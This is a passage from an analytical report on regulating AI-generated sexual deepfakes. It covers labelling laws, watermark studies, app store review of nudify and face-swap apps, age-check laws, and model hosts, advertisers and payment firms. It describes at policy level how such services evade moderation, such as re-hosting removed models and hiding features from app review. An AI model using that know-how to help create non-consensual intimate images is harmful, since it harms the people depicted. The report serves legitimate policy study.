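The *California AI Transparency Act* also took effect on 2 August 2026, after the legislature delayed it by seven months through AB 853. The act covers generators of images, video and audio with more than a million monthly users. Its most important difference from the EU's rules is that it places a firm duty on platforms. From 1 January 2027, the act requires large platforms to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. They must also tell users that the data exists and let them inspect it on the platform, in a downloaded copy or through a link, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They may not knowingly strip the data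 if keeping it is technically feasible.

AB 853 also covers sites that offer AI systems for download. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* summarises this part as a ban on distributing systems that don't comply. The ban could help with open models, although users can still modify them after downloading. The law applies to camera makers last, in 2028. Their role is to prove that real photographs are real, which may become easier than labelling AI-made content as such content gets more common.

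A platform that checks a screenshot will find no provenance data and then has no further duty under the Act. The penalties are also small. According to TechInformed, the fine is $5,000 per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. A platform with one continuing violation would owe about $1.8 million after a year, which a large company could easily treat as a running cost. The state senate removed several duties on platforms and camera makers from the bill in September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025).

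A further rewrite, SB 1000, was pending when the Act took effect. It would extend the law to smaller generators by removing the user threshold. According to CalMatters, it would also require the hidden mark to record whether AI created the content or only altered it. That might prevent some of the confusion that photographers on Meta's platforms complained about.

**China.** The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect that September. They cover more of the relay than either Western law. Platforms must check each file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, and choose among three notices:

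- If the metadata contains a hidden AI label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content as AI-made, the notice describes it as possibly AI-generated.
- If neither is present but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice describes it as suspected AI-generated.

The third notice could flag some screenshots that would go undetected under California's law. Platforms may also put it on real content by mistake. The word "suspected" makes that mistake less serious, but a photographer whose real picture carries the notice may still lose a sale.

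When app stores review an app, they must also ask whether it generates content with AI and, if it does, check its labelling. This is a promising way to reach small app makers that no regulator would otherwise inspect, provided the store tests the app's output and doesn't just read the paperwork.

China's rules also let a generator give a user a file without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a record for at least six months. The record helps the police trace a fake afterwards but doesn't help the people who see it first.

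### How many generators add marks

The best test of generators predates these duties. Rijsbosch and colleagues chose 50 popular image generators from search results, Apple's App Store and the model-hosting site Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each, usually one of "a PhD student" and one deepfake of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They checked the files for provenance data and known watermarks, and read the companies' documentation.

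Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) added a hidden mark, and five of those marked only some of their images. Twelve used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark. Google's Gemini used both. The results depended heavily on where the system's model came from.

| Source of the model | Systems tested | Systems that added a hidden mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own model | 10 | 8 |
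| A named model from another company | 15 | 6 |
| A model running on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| An undisclosed model | 15 | 3 |

Labelling therefore often failed at the first handover between companies. For example, Stability AI marked images in its own product, but the researchers found no mark when they ran its models through Hugging Face's standard tool. Visible labels were even rarer. Nine systems added them, and five of those let users remove them, in some cases by paying for a subscription, which gives the company a financial reason not to make the label permanent.

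The 38% figure could be somewhat too low, because the researchers could have missed secret watermarks, and saving images without a download button may have deleted some metadata. It is also a share of products rather than images. Most of the biggest generators add marks, so the share of AI images that start out with one is probably higher.

The new EU duty should raise the numbers, but perhaps not among the companies that most need it. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories to the code by 18 November, including 103 for the part on generators. Of the ten companies in the study that used their own image models, only OpenAI and Google had signed. xAI, Midjourney and Stability AI had not. Companies that have not signed can comply with the law in other ways, but regulators will have to examine each one's methods separately. Location is another obstacle, because only three of the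 40 systems the researchers found outside Hugging Face had a provider in an EU country.

### How often platforms show a label

Platforms did no better in 2025, when the publication The Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. That same year, The Washington Post uploaded one video from OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA data, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

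A single video can't show how often each platform fails, but this one had the right data when it was uploaded, so the failure must have happened after that. Missing marks can't fully explain the results of the larger test either, because The Indicator found that Google and Meta missed content from their own generators. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, writes that Meta has been working on labels since February 2024. A company that runs both the generator and the platform doesn't need an industry standard to recognise its own output, so the obstacle is more likely to be the company's priorities.

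### Whether labels change what viewers believe

Experiments on viewers have had mixed results. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate, whether it was true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of a label calling the headline false. An AI label like this makes people a little more doubtful in general but doesn't help them tell truth from falsehood.

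Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found no such effect in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, labeled as the work of an AI, labeled as the work of a human expert, or unlabeled. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved or how accurate they thought the message was. This may be because readers can judge an argument for themselves but have to take a headline on trust.

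Labels should matter most on realistic video, which neither experiment tested. In the three experiments in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first received a warning that the video was fake. Many still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

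If that result holds outside the laboratory, a label is a poor substitute for removing a damaging fake of a real person. According to the Commission's guidelines, a label does not affect whether content is illegal, so a platform must assess a complaint about a labelled deepfake like any other complaint.

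## How app stores admit, rank and remove AI apps

Apple and Google can act before anyone makes a fake picture, because they decide which apps people can find in the App Store on iPhones and the Play Store on most Android phones. Both companies ban nudify apps, but testers found dozens in each store during 2026, including many that a 13-year-old's account could download.

### The steps between a developer and a phone

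An AI app normally goes through these steps:

1. The developer submits the app with a description, a privacy policy and answers to questions about its content.
2. Apple or Google reviews the app against its rules.
3. The developer's answers produce an age rating, which parental controls use to decide what a child may download.
4. The store's software ranks the app in search results and may suggest search terms that lead to it.
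5. The developer can buy advertisements that show the app more prominently.
6. If users pay for subscriptions or credits inside the app, Apple or Google takes a commission of up to 30%.
7. If the company later finds a violation, it can remove the listing and end the developer's account.

The two companies therefore have several chances to stop a harmful app, although they don't see the photographs that people put into it.

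Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group. Its *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* (January 2026) counted apps that could digitally undress people. *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* (April 2026) covered search results and advertising. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (October 2026) described what a young teenager could install. The group tested the apps with AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist.

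| Test | Method | Apps that could undress someone | Lifetime totals for those apps | Removals the group reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Searches in both stores, plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 47 Apple and 55 Google listings | 705 million downloads, $117 million | 27 by Apple, 31 by Google |
| April | Seven searches per store, top ten results of each | 18 of 46 Apple apps, 20 of 49 Google apps | 483 million downloads, $122 million | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google |
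| October | Fourteen searches from four teenage accounts, top 15 results of each | 135 different apps | 5.5 billion downloads, $3.9 billion | 25 by Apple, 6 by Google |

The 102 listings in January were for 64 different apps, because 38 were in both stores. The 40% share in April applies only to searches that the group chose because they seemed likely to turn up such apps, so it doesn't measure how common the apps are in the stores as a whole.

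The counts also depend on the definition of "undress", which in all three includes putting someone in a bikini or similar clothing. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the group didn't specify how many of the 135 could produce full nudity, and that Apple disputes the nudify label for some editing apps. Apple has a point, since showing someone in different clothes is an ordinary function of a shopping or photo app. But many of the women targeted by Grok's users were also shown in bikinis, so leaving these apps out entirely would be wrong. In January and April the group used only free features, so it probably missed some apps.

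### What app review misses

App store review should catch a nudify app before anyone can install it, but the developer's description may not reveal what the app can do. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) examines apps that put one person's face on another person's body. People use these apps to joke with friends and to make fake nudes.

The researchers, from Cornell and Georgetown universities, found 420 apps by searching both stores. They tested the 155 that worked and let users supply both pictures. With each app, they tried to put four AI-generated faces on nude bodies, using a lighter-skinned man and woman and a darker-skinned man and woman. They called an app unsafe if it completed all four swaps and safe if it refused all four.

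| Result | App Store | Play Store | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Partly safe | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Safe | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |
| Total | 85 | 70 | 155 |

In eight of the 16 partly safe apps, the filter failed only on pictures of people with darker skin. A reviewer who tested only one picture could easily approve an app that protects some people and not others.

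None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned making nudes. Daffalla and colleagues found that neither an app's popularity nor its terms of service or privacy policy predicted whether it was safe. Only 52 apps had terms that banned sexually explicit content, and those apps were no more likely than the others to have a filter. A reviewer will therefore learn very little about an app's safety from its description and policies, and has to try the app.

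Testing the apps is not expensive. The researchers had to pay to use the face-swap feature in 78 of them, and the fees came to roughly $440 in total, based on the average prices they report. Staff time would cost more, and a store would have to repeat its tests when developers update their apps. Still, the burden is small compared with the likely harm, which is the comparison the Hand formula requires. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the scale of the problem was "pretty surprising" but its causes less so. He said the underlying models were not built to avoid this use, and neither the developers nor Apple and Google were taking the necessary precautions.

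The difference between the stores may come partly from their rules. Google required apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no specific rule about this at the time of the study. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but the stores differ in other ways too, so Google's rule may explain only some of it. Even with the rule, 59% of the Play Store apps failed. Such a rule seems unlikely to work well if nobody checks whether developers follow it.

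The study is limited because the researchers searched for only one phrase, left out apps that only edit video, and used AI-generated pictures, which some filters may treat differently from photographs. They labeled an app "unsafe" if it lacked a working filter, so the label doesn't show that anyone has used the app to abuse someone.

Some developers may not know what their apps can do. In April the Tech Transparency Project found a chat and photo app that produced a topless picture of a test figure. Its developer, based in Tokyo, said he was using Grok to generate images and had no idea it could make such extreme content, and he then tightened the settings. A store that tested the app before listing it could probably have prevented the problem with a single message to the developer.

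### Age ratings based on developers' answers

Apple and Google both base age ratings on what developers tell them, and the Tech Transparency Project blames much of the children's access on this self-reporting. Google replied in April that the International Age Rating Coalition, an outside body, sets the ratings in Google's store. Both can be true, because the coalition bases its ratings on a questionnaire that the developer fills in.

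The age ratings can be inconsistent. Google's store rated one app in the January test for ages 13 and up, while Apple's rated it for 9 and up. Google's store rated another for all ages, while Apple's rated it for 17 and over. In April the group found 31 nudify apps with ratings that allowed minors to use them.

For the October test, the group set up two accounts in each store for a 13-year-old American boy and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. Neither company had suggested the controls during set-up. According to EconoTimes, the accounts could get the following numbers of apps:

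| Account | Without parental controls | With parental controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 61 | 24 |
| Google | 47 | 51 |

Parental controls reduced the number by about 60% on Apple's store but had no useful effect on Google's, where the number was slightly higher on the controlled account, probably because search results differed. A parental control can only compare a child's age with an app's rating, so it fails if the rating is wrong. 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary, describes a face-swap app that Apple's store listed as suitable from age four, although the app's icon showed a sex act.

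The researchers approved downloads through the linked parent accounts whenever the rating allowed them. The test therefore shows that a parent who trusts the rating could approve one of these apps by mistake, but not that a child could install one without a parent's knowledge. It also did not measure how many teenagers use such apps or make pictures of other children. Later in-app purchases did not alert the parent accounts. Apple said these purchases should have required approval and that it was investigating.

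Accurate ratings would solve only part of the problem. Some developers responded to the January test by raising their apps' age ratings. A higher rating keeps younger children away from the app, but it doesn't protect the person in the photograph from adult users.

### Search results and advertisements

People can discover nudify apps through an app store's search page. In April, Apple's suggested search terms led the Tech Transparency Project to nine nudify apps, and Google's led to two. In three of the seven Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for an app that could digitally undress a woman. Two of the Google searches showed a scrolling row of dozens of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic.

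The companies can defend a missed review more easily than the advertising, because a reviewer might reasonably overlook a feature in one of the many apps that developers submit. Apple sells and places all the ads in its store, so it took money to show these apps to people who searched for words like "deepfake". Both companies also have rules against sexual ads, and could have checked these ads against them before accepting the money.

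By October, both stores were blocking searches for four of the most explicit terms, and Apple was blocking a fifth. In April, searches for some of the same terms had led straight to nudify apps, so this is a real improvement, and one that was easy to make. However, more ordinary searches for photo and video tools still turned up the apps, and both companies still showed ads for them to the teenage accounts.

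### What the download and revenue totals count

The totals in these tests are estimates of app downloads and sales from the firm AppMagic. They cover every use of each app, so they don't measure how many people made nude images. A photo editor's download total includes people who removed a lamp post from a holiday picture as well as people who made a nude image of a classmate. The study by Daffalla and colleagues includes one face-swap app with more than 100 million Android installs, and most of its users presumably never made a nude image.

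Between April and October, reported downloads rose about elevenfold, from 483 million to 5.5 billion, and revenue rose about 32-fold. This is probably because the October searches included ordinary terms for editing photos and making videos, which would bring in large general-purpose apps. The nudify trade can't plausibly have grown that much in six months.

In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026), campaign director at the women's rights group UltraViolet, writes that the two companies made $3.9 billion from these apps. That figure is what the apps earned, and Apple and Google receive a commission of up to 30%. If the figure represents what customers paid, the commission would be at most about $1.2 billion.

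Nobody has published the share that came from fake nudes. If it were 2%, an invented figure, customers would have spent $78 million on them and the two companies would have received at most $23 million between them, a tiny amount for either. The cost of checking seems to explain their conduct better than the profit does, as with the cloud and payment firms that serve nudify websites. The Tech Transparency Project suspects that the money made them less vigilant, and reports that neither company would say what it does with revenue from apps that break its rules. Returning that money to customers or giving it to victims would be a simple way to answer the suspicion.

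### What removal achieves

Apple and Google can act quickly after a complaint. In January, Google removed 31 of the 55 apps within hours of telling CNBC that it was still reviewing them. Of the 135 apps in the October test, the companies had removed at most 31 by 28 September. The lower share may partly reflect disagreement about which apps broke the rules.

Removal stops new downloads but doesn't delete the app from phones that already have it. The Tech Transparency Project found that apps Apple and Google had removed still worked on its test phones. Most face-swap apps seem to send pictures to a server for processing. Of the 98 apps in the Cornell and Georgetown study whose privacy policies mentioned face data, only 17 processed it on the phone. The developer, or the company that runs its servers, could therefore often switch off the feature for existing users, but a developer who has just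 lost a listing has little reason to.

Google's security service for Android, Play Protect, can already disable dangerous apps on people's phones. Removing nudify apps from the store would be much more effective if Play Protect also disabled the copies already installed. Google would then be disabling software that people chose to install. That is reasonable for an app that only makes fake nude images of people, but much less reasonable for a photo editor that lacks a filter to block such images.

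Threatening to remove an app can be more useful than removing it. When the group retested some of January's apps in the spring, three that had produced nudes no longer did, apparently because their developers had added filters, although they still put women in bikinis. This was probably better than removing the listings, because the lawful functions remained available and existing users could no longer make nudes either.

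### Demands on Apple and Google

Politicians began pressing Apple and Google during the Grok scandal in January. In *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Senator Wyden's office, three Democratic senators called on the companies to remove X and Grok until Elon Musk dealt with the sexualised images. The senators argued that leaving the apps up would undermine the companies' claim, made in court as well as elsewhere, that their stores are safer than downloading software directly. Women's groups made the same demand. X promised restrictions, and both apps stayed in the stores.

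Removing X would also have kept new users off a large social network because of one feature. Removing only the standalone Grok app would have been easier to justify, but it would not have stopped Grok from posting images on X. Apple's reported threat to remove Grok was a more moderate use of the same power. The Tech Transparency Project tested Grok's own apps for its April report and left them out of its count because they refused to undress women in uploaded pictures. That result covers only the requests the group tried, and Virginia's lawsuit alleges that users could still make such images in the app after January.

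On 1 April, Senator Jon Ossoff's office (2026) asked Apple how many people it employs to identify nudify apps, how many user reports it had received about them, how many it had found through its own checks, and what it did about each. These are the right questions, because the public tests show only what outsiders found. Apple's answers would help show whether its review catches nearly all of these apps or whether the company mostly waits for journalists to point them out.

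EPIC (2026), a privacy group, reports that a coalition of 55 civil society organisations asked state attorneys general on 19 May to take Apple and Google to court. In mid-July the San Francisco city attorney, David Chiu, sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, eight on Apple's store and five on Google's. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) says the letters gave them 28 days to remove the apps and end their relationships with the developers.

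Chiu's argument focuses on payments. According to TechSpot, the letters describe both companies as accomplices in selling illegal deepfake pornography, because they host the apps, handle the payments and keep a share. California law prohibits knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding the creation of such images. Focusing on payments may help the city get around Section 230, because the companies take the payments themselves. A court could still find that the claim is really about hosting someone else's app.

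The city also has to show what the companies knew. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) reports that the letters cite the January and April tests as warnings. The tests are good evidence that Apple and Google knew about the general problem, and stronger evidence that they knew about any app that was named in the tests and left up. The tests are weaker evidence for an app that nobody had reported. Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps and was ending their developers' accounts.

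Apple changed its rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the teenage accounts. Apps must now prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and Apple clarified its rule against features that developers hide during review. Apple calls adding nudify functions after review a "malicious tactic" and told the group that it removes developers who do this. Google said it does not allow apps that nudify people, and had suspended violating apps and restricted related searches.

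Apple's new rule is similar to the policy Google already had. Based on the face-swap study, it could noticeably reduce the share of unsafe apps, but many would remain unless Apple also tests apps.

A few weeks later, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) described a network of more than 400 apps and websites that presented themselves as ordinary tools. Researchers traced the network to developers in China and a company in Hong Kong. The number of store listings was presumably smaller, since the total includes websites. The network suggests that a store should investigate developers as well as individual apps, because a company that finds one bad app can check everything else from the same source. It doesn't show that Apple's new rule failed, since many of the apps were probably there before the rule. AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on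 Apple after teen access* (2026) reports that by 18 November, senators were warning Apple and other companies that Congress would act if they didn't.

### Age checks under the Texas law

Several American states have tried to protect children by making app stores check users' ages. Texas passed one of the strictest of these laws, the App Store Accountability Act, in 2025. It works like this:

1. When someone in Texas opens an account, the store must use a commercially reasonable method to verify whether they are under 13, aged 13 to 15, aged 16 or 17, or an adult.
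2. The store must link a minor's account to the account of a parent or guardian, whose age and authority it also has to verify.
3. It must get the parent's consent each time the minor wants to download an app, buy one or pay for something inside it.
4. It must tell the developer the user's age group and whether the parent has consented.
5. The developer must give the app an age rating, explain it, and use the information from the store to apply any age restrictions.

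The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a technology trade association and a student group each sued, and on 23 December 2025 Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, blocked it with a preliminary injunction. Pitman compared the law to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door and ask a parent before selling any book to a child. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment because it restricted access to a huge amount of lawful speech when the state could have targeted harmful material more narrowly. Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court.

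Six months earlier, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court had upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. That decision makes age checks for pornography easier to defend, but it offers less support for a law that also covers apps for news, Bible study and homework.

The privacy objection is that everyone must prove their age so that the store can identify the children. Depending on the method, an adult might need to show an identity document or a payment card before downloading a weather app. The law does limit what data stores can collect for this purpose. Supporters can also fairly say that one check by a store is less intrusive than separate checks by dozens of apps, and that Apple and Google already know a lot about their users. But the law requires the store to pass a child's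 age group to the developer of almost any app the child uses, which would include the developer of a nudify app that got through with a false rating.

Requiring parental consent might also prevent a teenager whose parents are absent or abusive from installing an app about domestic violence or mental health. A parent who has to approve every free game may soon stop reading the requests.

A law like this would have done little about the apps in the October test. The test accounts gave their true age, but Apple and Google compared it with app ratings that were often wrong. Under the Texas law, a parent would still see the developer's rating and might approve the app. Lawmakers who mainly want to keep children away from nudify apps would do better to have someone check the ratings. A 2025 California law is less intrusive, because the account holder states the user's age at set-up without providing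 documents, but it has the same weakness.

### How far the law should make stores responsible

The case for placing some legal duty on app stores is strong. Most of the developers are out of reach of American courts. Only three of the 70 Android face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues studied had developers based in the United States. Almost all of the developers depend on the same two companies to reach phone users, and those companies already review every app, earn money from many of them, and have had repeated warnings.

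American law requires little of app stores. Daffalla and colleagues point out that the Take It Down Act's removal duty probably doesn't apply to them, because they list the tools but don't host the pictures, and that Section 230 largely shields them from legal claims about other people's apps. A law requiring filters in image software could also face a First Amendment challenge, because some nude images are lawful and consensual. The EU, by contrast, has designated Apple's and Google's app stores as very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, so both companies must assess and reduce the systemic risks from the apps they list. China's labelling rules add a specific check to app review by requiring stores to ask about an app's AI functions.

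The main argument against such duties is that they give Apple and Google more power over which software people can use. On an iPhone outside the EU and a few other places, an app that Apple rejects generally has no other way to reach ordinary users. Android phones are more open, but most people use Google's store. If the law punishes the two companies for carrying harmful apps but not for rejecting good ones, they have the same reason as social platforms to remove too much.

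App stores may also remove apps to please a government. According to Senator Wyden's office, Apple and Google quickly took down apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement activity, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. The senators cited the removals to show that the companies can act fast when they want to. The removals are also a good reason to worry about a broad duty to remove "harmful" apps, since officials would use it against apps they dislike.

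The fear is less convincing for a narrow rule about nudify functions. The companies already forbid these functions, so a law would not give them a new power to decide what is acceptable. Developers can also usually comply without leaving the store. Thirty of the face-swap apps refused every nude picture, and those that charged for face swaps cost about the same as the unsafe apps, averaging $5.30 compared with $5.47.

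The law should therefore first require the developer to add a filter, and require the app's removal only if the developer doesn't. Banning every photo editor without a good filter would remove tools that millions of people use harmlessly.

A reasonable duty would make large stores test AI image apps for this function before listing them and periodically afterwards, check ratings instead of relying on developers' answers, and refuse advertising for apps they haven't tested. A store that did this properly would not be liable for an app it missed. It would have to give developers reasons for its decisions and a quick appeal, and publish the numbers Ossoff asked for. Lawmakers would also need to protect testers. Daffalla and colleagues recommend a safe harbour for good-faith tests with AI-generated nudes, because companies may otherwise worry that the tests are illegal.

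The effect on small developers is harder to judge. A two-person company might wait weeks for a test or lose sales over a filter that blocks swimwear, and an appeal to Apple or Google may be slow. Letting people install apps from other stores would reduce these risks, but it would also give nudify apps another way onto phones. Lawmakers can't avoid this conflict entirely, but they could lessen it by applying the same narrow duty to every large store and leaving other decisions about lawful software to users.

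## Model-hosting sites, advertising networks and payment firms

A nudify service that operates outside the app stores still needs an image model, a way to find customers, a server and a way to take money. Other companies supply these without publishing any fake pictures themselves. If one company refuses, the abuse may continue, because the same model or payment service is often available elsewhere.

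### How researchers mapped the suppliers

Three 2026 studies map this trade using different evidence. Ding and colleagues used published sources and focused on technologies that several sources had documented, so their map probably covers well-known suppliers better than obscure ones.

In *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues studied what the makers of these images tell each other. They collected 282,154 comments from a long-running thread on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, all from June to November 2025. They labelled 400 of the 4chan posts by hand and used software to label the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.92 at spotting the tools people mentioned and 0.68 at judging what the posters were doing.

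*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) covers 24,105 fake sexual images and videos identified in 41 days on another 4chan board. Detection software traced 42% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family of models and 67% of the videos to a model called Wan, both of which anyone can download. About 56% of the items showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research. Part of that difference probably comes from the choice of site, because earlier researchers studied MrDeepfakes, which accepted only celebrities as targets.

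Hugging Face, Civitai, Telegram and Grok appear in all three studies. The two 4chan studies also found the file-sharing services Gofile and Catbox.

None of the studies tested an intervention or ranked several by their effect. Medeiros and colleagues come closest. They call payment firms, model hosts and file-sharing services chokepoints, but their list of targets starts with "educators", the people who teach others. Educators wrote 1.3% of the 4chan posts. Of the 71 named users who started making images during the study, 40 had already had contact with an educator. This suggests that educators help people start, but keen learners would look for help anyway, and over 95% of posts were anonymous. Cui and colleagues prefer that hosts block harmful models before publication, because deleting them later works badly. Both groups doubt that one company acting alone would be enough.

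### What model-hosting sites allow

Most of the models in dispute are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that change what a general image model produces. Someone can train one on as few as 20 photographs of a person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found about 34,400 models on Civitai with a "celebrity" tag, 80% of them LoRAs. One user had uploaded 975, under 3% of the total, and half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Suspending a few busy accounts would therefore have left most of the models in place.

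Besides storing files, Civitai let users offer "bounties", payments for a model made to order. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most bounties were for LoRAs. A buyer can reuse a LoRA indefinitely and pass it on, so one sale can lead to thousands of images.

Hosting sites have different rules. GitHub, where programmers share code, bars projects designed for making fake intimate images. That rule depends on a project's apparent purpose, which its author can describe in neutral terms. For example, *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) reports that the face-swapping program FaceSwap has a "zero-tolerance" policy on sexual content but no technical barrier against it.

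Since May 2025, Civitai has banned any content based on a real person's likeness, sexual or not. This blunt rule also excludes parody and models people make of themselves. But it is easier to apply than a rule that requires moderators to guess what users will do with a model, because they only have to recognise that the person is real.

*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) describes how takedown procedures at hosts like GitHub and Hugging Face follow copyright's notice-and-takedown rules. These procedures are of limited use to a woman who finds a model that generates images of her, because she often doesn't own the copyright in the photographs used to train it. The Take It Down Act probably doesn't help her either, because it covers images and not the models that make them.

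A 2026 law in England and Wales makes it a crime to create or supply a generator intended for making fake intimate images, according to Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* that, under German law, someone who publishes a model could in some cases be liable for assisting a user who makes child abuse images with it.

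Even a host that wants to help may find it hard to check a complaint that a model makes fake nudes of a particular person. Platforms can recognise copies of a known image by its digital fingerprint, but Mai and colleagues say there is no equivalent for models made to depict one person. The obvious test is to run the model and compare the results with the person's photograph, but this would create new fake nudes of them. Researchers can detect some models specialised for child abuse images without generating any pictures, but they cannot yet do this for models of a particular adult.

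This problem is less serious for models of celebrities. Cui and colleagues identified 492 different targets from the models' titles, and a host can do the same. The problem is more serious when the uploader has hidden the name.

### Why a removed model keeps circulating

Anyone who has downloaded an open model has a complete working copy. It runs on their own computer without contacting the host, and they can upload it to another site or share it directly with other users. On 4chan, people post guides with links to the copies, and they link to the guides again in each new thread.

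Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the models of real people. According to 404 Media, a technology news site, users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and that effort produced the copies on Hugging Face. Advance notice is fair to people who made lawful models, but here it also gave users time to copy the models being removed.

Complaints can also make the problem worse. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how the artist SamDoesArts complained to Civitai about a model that imitated his style. Staff replied, boasting that his complaint had led many more users to make similar models.

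Almost all of the sexual models that Cui and colleagues found through the 4chan board (98.7%) came from a single archive site, which the researchers didn't name to avoid sending it visitors. The original host had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once. This figure doesn't show how often removals fail, because the researchers counted only links that still worked and so missed any model that had disappeared for good. If one archive supplies nearly all of these models, the companies that keep it online may be able to achieve more than another round of deletions at Civitai would.

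Removal makes some models harder to find. Medeiros and colleagues quote a 4chan user who, two months after the ban, had found a model of one celebrity but couldn't find models of two others.

A ban on celebrity models does little to protect the classmate in the photograph, because a general undressing model or a video model like Wan needs only one picture of her. A teenager is also more likely to use a paid service than to install a model himself, and a paid service has to attract customers.

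### How nudify services find customers

Search engines have made these services easy to find. Ding and colleagues cite a test by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who ran 6,000 Google searches about 100 public figures. When a search combined a name with "deepfake", the first page almost always included a deepfake pornography site. In another audit they cite, searches for terms like "nudify" on Google, Yahoo and Bing all returned at least one nudify service in the first 20 results. People who type these words already have some interest, but search engines save them the work of finding a service.

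On 22 August 2025, 47 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo about search results for "undress apps". They pointed out that a search for how to build a bomb mostly leads to official and scholarly pages, and a search about suicide methods brings up helplines (State Attorneys General, 2025). Searches for "undress apps" led to tools and ranked lists with no warning. The comparison is persuasive because it shows that the companies already know how to redirect a dangerous search.

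Advertising can reach people who weren't looking for nudify apps. Journalists have documented thousands of advertisements for these apps on Instagram. The research firm Graphika counted over 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023.

In June 2025, Instagram's owner, Meta, sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind a network of nudify apps called Crush AI, in a case reported by The Indicator. Meta filed the suit in Hong Kong to stop the company from advertising on its platforms, and said the company had repeatedly got around Meta's ad review. A lawsuit is useful against an advertiser that keeps coming back under new accounts, but it comes after the ads have run and Meta has taken the money, and it works only if Meta can identify the company. Meta could address the problem earlier by checking advertisers' identities before selling them ads, as the European Commission wants it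 to do to combat scams.

Minnesota's 2026 ban on nudification technology, which xAI is challenging, also forbids advertising such services, as Mai and colleagues note.

Customers do some of the advertising. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned at least one of 54 commercial services. Two-thirds of these posts and comments contained a referral link, which typically earns the poster free credits if someone signs up or pays. One post about a Telegram undressing bot attracted about 380 replies with referral links. None of the ten most active promoters had been banned from the communities where they posted.

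The most frequently mentioned service changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel users' credits, and mentions of it then fell sharply. The drop suggests that much of the promotion depends on free credits, but it doesn't prove that fewer people made fake nudes, because some users moved to other services. Reddit could probably disrupt the promotion with little effort by blocking links that contain known referral codes.

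### Payment firms and the case of Civitai

The attorneys general sent a second letter on the same day to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple. They asked each company how it finds and cuts off sellers of deepfake tools, and asked it to commit to doing more. They argued that payment firms already ban harmful businesses in their terms and should look for these sellers instead of waiting for complaints. Some sellers displayed the payment firms' logos on their websites, so those sellers would not have been hard to find.

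The letter made no legal claim and set no deadline. But in *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025), one signatory, the South Carolina Attorney General, told the companies to stop or "face potential legal consequences".

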